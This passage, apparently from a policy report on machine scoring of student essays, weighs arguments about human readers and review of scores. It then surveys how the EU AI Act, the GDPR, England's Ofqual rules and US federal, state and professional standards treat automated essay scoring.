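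There is little data on who uses these procedures, but the Texas counts show large differences between districts. Dallas and Arlington together made nearly half of the requests reported statewide in 2025, although they teach fewer than one in twenty of the state's students. The figures come from separate news reports and may not cover exactly the same tests, but that would not explain such a large imbalance. Students in a district that submits thousands of tests have a much better chance of a correction than students whose parents have to find the form themselves.

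These counts don't show whether richer families or native English speakers make more requests, though fees like those for STAAR and the TOEFL are an obvious deterrent for people with little money.

A programme could have people read every essay that leaves a student just below a pass mark, so that catching errors depends less on families' money and persistence. This would cost more than waiting for complaints, and it would still miss students whose scores were too far below the mark to be checked.

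## Should a human be required to score or to decide?

Almost everyone who writes about machine scoring wants people involved somehow. A New Zealand union, in the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*, puts it the way many others do. But that slogan fits at least three different demands:

- A person reads every essay.
- A person can overrule any score that a student or teacher questions.
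- People monitor the system as a whole, by checking samples of its scores and stopping it if it goes wrong.

Texas checks a random sample of machine-scored responses and lets families request a rescore, but people scored only about 28% of the written responses in spring 2024. State officials can therefore truthfully say that humans oversee the scoring even when no person has read a particular student's essay.

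Burstein and LaFlair call human oversight "essential" in high-stakes tests. By this they mean that experts review machine-written questions, evaluate the accuracy of machine scores and verify suspected cheating. They work for Duolingo, which sells an English test with automated scoring. This kind of oversight would not require the company to have a person read each essay.

A 2013 petition by writing teachers and scholars went further than any of the three demands. It rejected machine scoring in high-stakes tests "even when procedures pair human and computer raters" (reprinted in Sassi and Gere, 2014, *Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment*). It also asked schools to stop buying scoring software and teachers to stop using machine scores to plan lessons. It claimed that machine scores hardly correlate with later writing performance, but in ETS's study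 of prospective graduate students, a human rater's scores predicted grades in writing courses only slightly better than e-rater's did.

### Do students deserve a reader?

Most objections to machine scoring would go away if the machines were good enough, but not the objection that no person reads the essay. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the main American association of English teachers, argues in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013) that the purpose of writing is to communicate with people. If nobody thinks a student's essay is worth reading, the student may conclude that it wasn't worth writing. *Can Machines Grade Essays* (Ravitch, 2013) quotes a critic who imagines a machine in almost perfect agreement with human readers and still objects that "NO ONE was actually reading the student’s writing".

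Chris Anson, a writing scholar, makes the same case at length in *Can't Touch This*, an essay from the 2000s. Anson also argued that it would be generations before computers interpreted ordinary prose as people do. In one example, "Frank wanted to go to the Bahamas. He picked up a newspaper", a reader guesses that Frank is looking for a way to travel. LLMs now routinely make this kind of inference, so that part of the essay is out of date. The objection about audience still stands because it never depended on how well the machine performed.

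One reply is that exam raters aren't much of an audience either. They don't know the student, can't write back and have to follow the rubric even if they love the essay. Anson concedes that high-stakes tests already lack much "intrinsic purpose". NCTE itself complains that testing programmes train people to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate. If raters are already a poor audience, students lose less when a machine replaces them.

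The argument is also about reading, which need not involve scoring. A teacher who reads and discusses a machine-scored essay gives the student an audience, which an anonymous rater who only assigns a score barely does. The argument is therefore strongest in the classroom and weakest on a visa test, where nobody will respond to what the test taker wrote.

Given teachers' heavy workloads, Anson instead accepts some machine feedback on practice writing but opposes machine scores for admission and placement. This is partly because students may write worse when they know no person will read their work, and the score would then misrepresent their ability. Anson acknowledged that researchers had hardly studied this. They could test it by giving students the same task and telling a random half that a machine would score it.

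In a statement, the Modern Language Association (MLA, 2026) accepts that generative AI might have "some utility" in assessment. But it opposes using AI as the primary means of assessing student writing and says that AI should never be the only grader of an essay. In MLA's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), members say they fear a "dead classroom" in which students' bots write for professors' bots. Requiring a human reader would keep professors from leaving the reading to bots, but it wouldn't stop students from using bots to write.

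### Unusual merit

A former grader of the Texas tests told the Austin Chronicle that 15 years ago a student could get full credit for a fantasy story. He doubts that a machine can appreciate an unconventional essay, and says that if one such student gets too low a score, that is "one time too many". The MLA also values teachers' experience in recognizing when rigid criteria would be unfair to a student.

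Human raters don't meet the former grader's standard either. In Texas, two raters give the same trait score only about two-thirds of the time, so one may reward an odd but brilliant essay that the other doesn't understand. Large programmes also train raters to follow the rubric, which limits how far they can reward qualities it doesn't cover.

If people read only the essays that an engine flags as unusual, they may miss others that need review. The Texas engine flags unfamiliar vocabulary, but a student can express an original idea in ordinary words, and the engine may then give the essay an ordinary score with high confidence. To find that essay, either a person has to read every essay, or someone who knows the student has to see the essay and its score and be able to object. The second option costs far less, and it is how a teacher in Lowell uncovered the Massachusetts scoring fault.

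### Answering for a score and contesting it

The MLA warns that AI grading systems can "avoid accountability for mistakes and bias". Unlike a machine, a person can explain a decision and face consequences for a careless one. On a large test, though, students never meet their raters and can't question them. The state or the testing company has to answer for the score, whether a person or a machine produced it. Accountability therefore requires an organisation with a duty to explain and correct its scores, which it can do without having a person read every essay.

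To contest a score, a student needs to see the essay and be told why it lost marks. The reviewer must have authority to change the score and should score the essay without seeing the machine's score. The review must be affordable and finish before the decision takes effect.

The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), for decades NCTE's branch for college writing teachers, supports a right of this kind. Its *Writing Assessment* (2006, revised 2022) recommends that students be able to "question and appeal" decisions about admission, placement and proficiency, and that course instructors either do the scoring or have a regular say in how it works. It criticises tests that "rely solely on machine scoring" alongside timed tests, but it doesn't call for a ban on combining human and machine scores.

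CCCC seems to have been more hostile in an earlier statement on digital writing, which its executive committee approved in February 2004. According to *The Silence of The Writing Teachers*, a review of an anthology on machine scoring, the writing scholar Carl Whithaus called that statement a "discourse of rejection" and pointed out that software was already assessing student writing.

In March 2026, CCCC members passed a resolution affirming that students and teachers may refuse to use generative AI in the writing classroom. The preamble, in CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), adds that professors should be open about any use of AI in grading and should never put students' work into a generative AI system without their consent. For that consent to be meaningful, students who refuse must be able to have a person grade their work instead. Four months later, NCTE dissolved CCCC, citing problems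 with governance, participation and finances. As of autumn 2026, NCTE had not decided where CCCC's position statements would go. NCTE's *CCCC Transition Team Previous Updates* (2026) describes the plans.

Some people would accept machine scores as long as a person makes the final decision, which helps only if that person has discretion. An admissions officer who may weigh a low writing score against a strong portfolio can correct for a bad score, but if the officer must reject every applicant below 4.0, the machine score in effect determines the decision.

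### Public trust

David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, told the Austin Chronicle that high-stakes tests work only if people "believe the results are fair, stable, and accurate". He doubts that Texas still has that trust. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that British students tend to be "vehemently opposed" to letting academics use AI in marking.

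A person need not read every essay. People might trust a test more because a teacher had signed off the scores, even if the teacher changed none of them. DeMatthews doesn't see the issue as "human versus AI" or consider the Texas rescoring results decisive. He worries that people "stop checking". The Texas Education Agency replies that it compares the engine with human raters throughout the scoring period and pauses scoring if the engine doesn't match them well enough. Outsiders can't judge how well this works unless the agency publishes the results, including any pauses.

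Monitoring also has to continue from year to year. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that developers will keep improving their engines, which could make one year's results hard to compare with the next. A school's average might rise because the new engine gives higher scores to essays of the same quality. One way to check is to rescore a sample of the previous year's essays with the new engine.

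### Human raters are inconsistent and biased too

Requiring people to score every essay would do students little good if people scored less well than engines. Aull cites research in which raters disagree even about what counts as an error of style. She also reports that Shermis and colleagues suggested developers could adjust an engine to stop it penalising nonstandard English, if they could isolate the relevant features. It would probably be harder to retrain thousands of raters who have had the same habit since school.

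But an engine trained on those raters' scores starts with their biases, and somebody has to find a bias before adjusting for it. A bias can also affect more students when a whole state uses one engine instead of thousands of raters. A rater who penalises sentence fragments takes marks from a few hundred students, while an engine that does so takes marks from every student who writes that way, on every essay and every retake. This is a good reason to monitor engines more closely than individual raters, but it doesn't show that a person must read every essay.

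Companies and teachers' associations both have interests in this question, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Companies benefit from claiming that their machines match human raters, while a requirement for human scoring protects the work and status of the associations' members. In a November announcement, EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), the grading company CoGrader reports that its software came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 Texas responses. Agreement within one point is an easy standard to meet on a short scale.

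### More readers or more essays?

American states planning tests for the Common Core in 2013 assumed that computers would score the writing. Education Week called automated scoring "pivotal" to keeping costs down and returning results quickly. A state that has to pay people to read every essay may set fewer of them. A Texas state spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

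More essays can produce a fairer result even if each score is less accurate, because a student's performance varies from one question to another. With invented figures, suppose that the choice of question contributes a variance of 0.5, a human rater's random error adds 0.2 and a machine's adds 0.3. The machine may also have a consistent bias against a student's style of writing, which extra essays don't reduce:

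average squared error = (question variance + scorer variance) ÷ number of essays + bias²

| Test | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One essay, human rater, no bias | 0.70 |
| Three essays, machine, no bias | 0.27 |
| Three essays, machine, bias of 0.3 points | 0.36 |
| Three essays, machine, bias of 0.7 points | 0.76 |

Most students are better off with three machine-scored essays than with one human-scored essay, but the opposite would be true for a student whom the machine consistently marks down by 0.7 points.

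NCTE would have teams of teachers assess portfolios, which are collections of work that students have written and revised over time, rather than choose between paying for readers and setting fewer essays. Kentucky, Nebraska, Vermont and California had experimented with this by 2013. NCTE says that portfolios and the existing national survey, NAEP, would together cost a fraction of what new machine-scored tests would, but its statement includes no costings. Teachers would also learn from reading the portfolios, a benefit that machine scoring doesn't offer.

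The savings from machine scoring don't have to go towards more writing. A college could use them to enlarge its classes, which the MLA explicitly opposes. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the Austin Chronicle that AI's role troubles her, but that she would "probably rather" the state spent money on classrooms than on people to read the test.

A rule requiring human scoring would burden poorer colleges most if it came without funding. According to *The Silence of The Writing Teachers*, Herrington and Moran found that many community colleges used machines to place students in writing courses, while elite colleges did not. Without a rule, students at richer colleges could be the only ones with a human reader.

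### Signing off scores

Requiring a teacher to approve each machine score can leave students with much the same scores as the software gave them. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw a wrong suggested grade left roughly half of the error in place. The requirement can also make things worse, because a teacher who approves 120 scores in an evening becomes responsible for mistakes they didn't have time to find.

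This is a strong objection to approving scores on sight, but not to blind scoring. If a school can't afford blind scoring for every essay, it would do better to have people score some essays blind than sign off on every score.

### How the answer depends on the decision

The arguments lead to different requirements for different uses of a score.

| Use | Who should read the essays | Who can overrule a score | What to monitor |
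|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | The teacher, some of the time | The student can ignore it | Whether the advice helps, and for whom |
| Course grades | The teacher | The teacher | Machine scores against teachers' blind scores |
| School ratings | People, for a random sample | An independent reviewer, if a school objects | Shifts between groups, schools and years |
| Graduation, admission or a visa | People, at least wherever the score could change the outcome | A reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's score, at no cost to the student | Wrong passes and failures in each group |

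People need to read fewer individual essays when the scores are used to rate schools, because each rating averages many essays and random errors largely cancel out. Consistent bias remains in the average, so monitoring for it matters more than rereading any particular essay.

When a score decides graduation or a visa, a programme could require that nobody fail on a machine score alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 students and an engine with random errors, about 1,850 fail. People would have to read those students' essays, less than a fifth of the total, to find the 610 who deserved to pass. This wouldn't satisfy NCTE, since most essays would still be scored without a human reader.

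It would also let the 350 students who passed but deserved to fail keep their passes. That may be acceptable on a graduation test. But some people take English tests to register as nurses or doctors, and patients may suffer if an applicant passes without good enough English. A test with that purpose needs people to read essays just above the pass mark as well as those below it.

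## What do laws, regulators and professional standards require?

England has the strictest of the rules described here, which bars exam boards from letting AI alone decide a mark in a regulated qualification. The European Union allows machine-only scoring under conditions, most of which do not apply until December 2027. American federal law doesn't prohibit it either, but states are expected to show that their tests are valid and reliable.

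| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Binding | National data protection authorities and courts |
| Ofqual's conditions for exam boards, England | Binding | Ofqual |
| Elementary and Secondary Education Act, US | Binding on states that take the funding | US Department of Education |
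| US civil rights laws | Binding | Federal agencies and courts |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, US | Guidance | Nobody directly |

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text of the annex listing them, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" and systems that determine admission or the level of education a person can get. A tool that grades seventh-grade homework can therefore be high-risk, as can one that scores a national exam. The Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, so ETS probably has to comply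 when a university in Dublin relies on a TOEFL score.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For systems on the list, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Until December 2027, the Act requires little of an exam board beyond measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the amendment also softened.

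Older engines may be exempt for longer. Under the 2024 text, a system already in use on the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Retraining an engine each year could therefore bring it under the rules sooner, if retraining counts as a significant change.

#### What the duties involve

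Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it, have different duties. An exam board that builds and uses its own scoring engine is both. A school that grades essays with a general chatbot may also be both, because anyone who uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to train and test scoring engines on essays that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases in the data and take steps to prevent them. These requirements cover the raters' scores as well as the essays, but the Act doesn't explain how to tell whether those scores are biased, or how many essays from a small group are enough.

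Checking a scoring engine for bias requires information about the students, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The 2026 amendment extends an exception for bias checks to more organisations, including those that use a scoring engine but don't develop one. The exception still applies only when such data are strictly necessary.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must state in the instructions along with the metrics used to measure it. The Act sets no minimum QWK. A provider could report a QWK of 0.65 and argue that this is appropriate for practice essays, but would have more trouble defending it for a graduation test.

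According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override a score and stop the system. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not achieve much. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read each essay. Its requirement that two people confirm certain results applies only to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

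The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers themselves to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. An exam board must therefore tell candidates about the scoring engine.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who suffer a serious adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A student could learn that an engine scored her essay and that the score put her below the pass mark, but the article doesn't clearly entitle her to know why the essay got a 3, and it doesn't entitle her to a rescore.

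It is also unclear when this right begins. The postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter, which took effect in August 2026. A student could therefore argue that she already has the right, but the exam board would reply that no engine is high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority. Each country decides how far the fines apply to public bodies, which include many exam boards.

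### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied to essay scoring since 2018, whether or not the scoring engine counts as AI. It covers exam essays because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers are personal data.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing an exam that a candidate needs for a degree or a job would very likely qualify, while a low score on a practice draft would not. There are three exceptions:

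- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if the person who signs it off never looks at the essay. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

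In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. A university that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 4.0 on a test draws on that score at least as strongly. An exam board might argue that it only supplies the score and that the university makes the decision, but the court rejected a similar argument in the SCHUFA case.

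### The rules applied to one exam board

An exam board in the EU might use an engine as the only marker of a language test for university applicants. From December 2027, the AI Act will classify the engine as high-risk because it evaluates what candidates have learned and its score decides their result. The board can still use it if the board and its supplier meet the Act's duties on data, accuracy and oversight.

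The GDPR is the more immediate obstacle. The board would struggle to show that machine marking is necessary for its contract with candidates, because people have marked such exams for decades. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Consent must be freely given, so candidates would need a real option of a human marker. The safest basis would be a national law that authorised machine marking and set safeguards. If the board relied on contract or consent instead, it would need people able to review contested scores.

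If people score every essay and the board uses the engine only to decide which essays need a second reader, as ETS did for the GRE in 2014, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply.

The engine might also fall outside the high-risk category. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, improve the result of a completed human activity, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A system of the last kind must not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. A second reader who scores the essay afresh seems to provide that review. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the board instead averaged the machine's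 score with the human one.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which could defeat the board's argument. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. An engine that estimates a named candidate's writing ability arguably does this. The board could reply that its engine evaluates one text rather than the person who wrote it, but that argument is risky because the purpose of the test is to find out how well the candidate writes.

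A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes into use, register the system, and show the documents to the authorities if they ask.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026. It published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

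### England's requirement for human judgement

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. The main reason, according to its policy paper (Ofqual, 2024), is that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. The rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, so software cannot be one. Ofqual is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency, and says it is taking a precautionary approach.

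The imagined board's first design would therefore break the rules in England, while its second would probably comply. *Using AI in marking* (2026), a January post on Ofqual's blog by two of the regulator's staff, describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training new markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

Designs between those two are harder to judge. Most statements of the rule refer to AI as the "sole" marker, but Ofqual's working paper says at one point that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. Either wording seems to rule out the Texas system, in which most responses keep their machine scores. It is less clear whether an exam board could comply by having a person approve each machine score. The working paper cites a legal argument that AI remains the decision-maker if people approve its decisions without scrutiny, but does not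 settle how much human involvement is enough.

It could also be unclear whether an essay-scoring engine counts as AI. Ofqual's 2024 policy distinguishes AI from computer marking in which human experts set the marking rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. An engine like e-rater fits neither description neatly, because a statistical method chooses its weights but it doesn't change once trained. The Texas Education Agency calls its own engine "not AI", but doing the same probably wouldn't help an English exam board, since the assessor would still have to be a person.

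The working paper imposes no new duties. It states that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and that an automated system used as the sole marker needs stronger evidence than one that checks people's marking. The evidence should also come from the qualification in which the system will be used, including its students and question types. The paper acknowledges principled arguments for machine marking under the right conditions, so the rule could change.

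Ofqual's rules currently cover GCSEs, A levels and the other qualifications it regulates, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves. In *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, the awarding body NCFE tells those markers that they remain fully accountable for marks when they use AI. Ofqual's rules do not cover university degrees or a teacher's everyday marking.

Ofqual can direct an exam board to comply with its rules, fine it up to 10% of its turnover or withdraw its recognition. British data protection law is less restrictive, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR with looser rules on automated decisions. People can still contest significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

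### United States

#### Federal rules for state tests

The Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on schools, requires states to test students in reading and maths. It doesn't specify whether people or machines must score them. The tests must be valid, reliable and of adequate technical quality for each purpose they are used for, and consistent with nationally recognised testing standards. States must also publish evidence of the tests' technical quality.

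The US Department of Education checks this through peer review, in which outside experts read the evidence a state submits. In its 2018 guide, the department asks for standardised scoring procedures and for evidence on reliability and on fairness across student groups. A state that uses a scoring engine therefore has to show that the engine works, but the law sets no minimum level of agreement with human scores and no share of essays that people must read. The department can attach conditions to a state's funding or withhold some of it. None of this applies to admissions tests or classroom grading.

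#### Civil rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include public schools and most colleges. Courts and agencies have long treated some failures to serve English learners as national-origin discrimination.

Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private plaintiffs suing under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination. Families could not win a case just by showing that an engine scores English learners 0.2 standard deviations lower than human raters do, even though that gap is twice the usual limit for a group. A vendor that never looked at the students' backgrounds can easily deny intent. Federal agencies could still act against unequal effects under their own regulations, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such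 cases low priority.

Students with disabilities have somewhat firmer protection. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require private companies that offer admissions and licensing exams to ensure, as best they can, that the results reflect a candidate's ability and not an impairment of sensory, manual or speaking skills. Candidates who have difficulty typing could cite this rule directly if an engine marked down their essays for being short.

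A student who fails an exit exam might also invoke the constitutional right to due process. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Florida could not deny diplomas based on a test that might cover material students hadn't been taught. In 2017 a federal judge allowed a due process claim by Houston teachers to go to trial because their district rated them with a secret formula and they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Neither case was about essays, but a student who can't find out how a machine scored her essay is in a similar position to the Houston teachers.

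#### State laws

State law may not settle the question either, as the Texas lawsuit showed.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people in areas that include education, according to *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026).

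Colorado's replacement for its AI Act will require organisations that use the technology it covers to give notice beforehand, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language and offer correction and meaningful human review, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. These duties would suit a college that used machine scores to decide admission, but they fit state testing less well. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition of an "adverse outcome", which centres on a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them a worse price or other terms. A low score that only lowers a school's rating doesn't obviously have either effect on a student.

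The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From January 2027, large for-profit businesses that use automated technology instead of people to decide on admissions, diplomas or certificates will have to notify people and generally let them opt out or appeal to a person. Similar English tests from Pearson, a for-profit company, and ETS, a nonprofit, could therefore face different rules.

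### Professional standards

The main American guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition has been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

Under Standard 4.19, developers of scoring engines should document what responses look like at each score level, and the theory and evidence behind the engine. According to the accompanying comment, there should be research before the engine goes into use, such as agreement rates with human raters, and evidence that it doesn't introduce systematic bias against particular groups. Under other standards, those who score tests should document the engine's accuracy, monitor the quality of scoring, and correct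 systematic errors. Schools should also consider relevant information beyond a single test score when making decisions that have a major effect on a student.

The *Standards* do not require human scoring or set a minimum level of agreement. The comment on Standard 4.19 also accommodates companies that want to keep their engines secret, partly because publishing the details could help coaches. These companies can describe the engine in general terms and have independent experts review it under a confidentiality agreement. This can reassure a testing body, but it does little to help a student understand why her essay lost marks.

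None of the three organisations can fine a testing company or stop it from using a scoring engine. The *Standards* have influence mainly because federal law refers to recognised testing standards, and because experts and courts use them to judge whether a test is sound. A state may also make them binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

In June 2024, the three organisations named a committee to revise the *Standards*, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). AERA and NCME were still inviting members' comments on the revision, including the chapter on scoring, at a 2026 conference session. The 2014 edition remains current, but it was written before anyone scored essays by prompting an LLM. A testing company controls when it changes its own engine, but a supplier can update an LLM without telling the company. The company's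 documentation under Standard 4.19 would then describe a model that no longer scores the essays.
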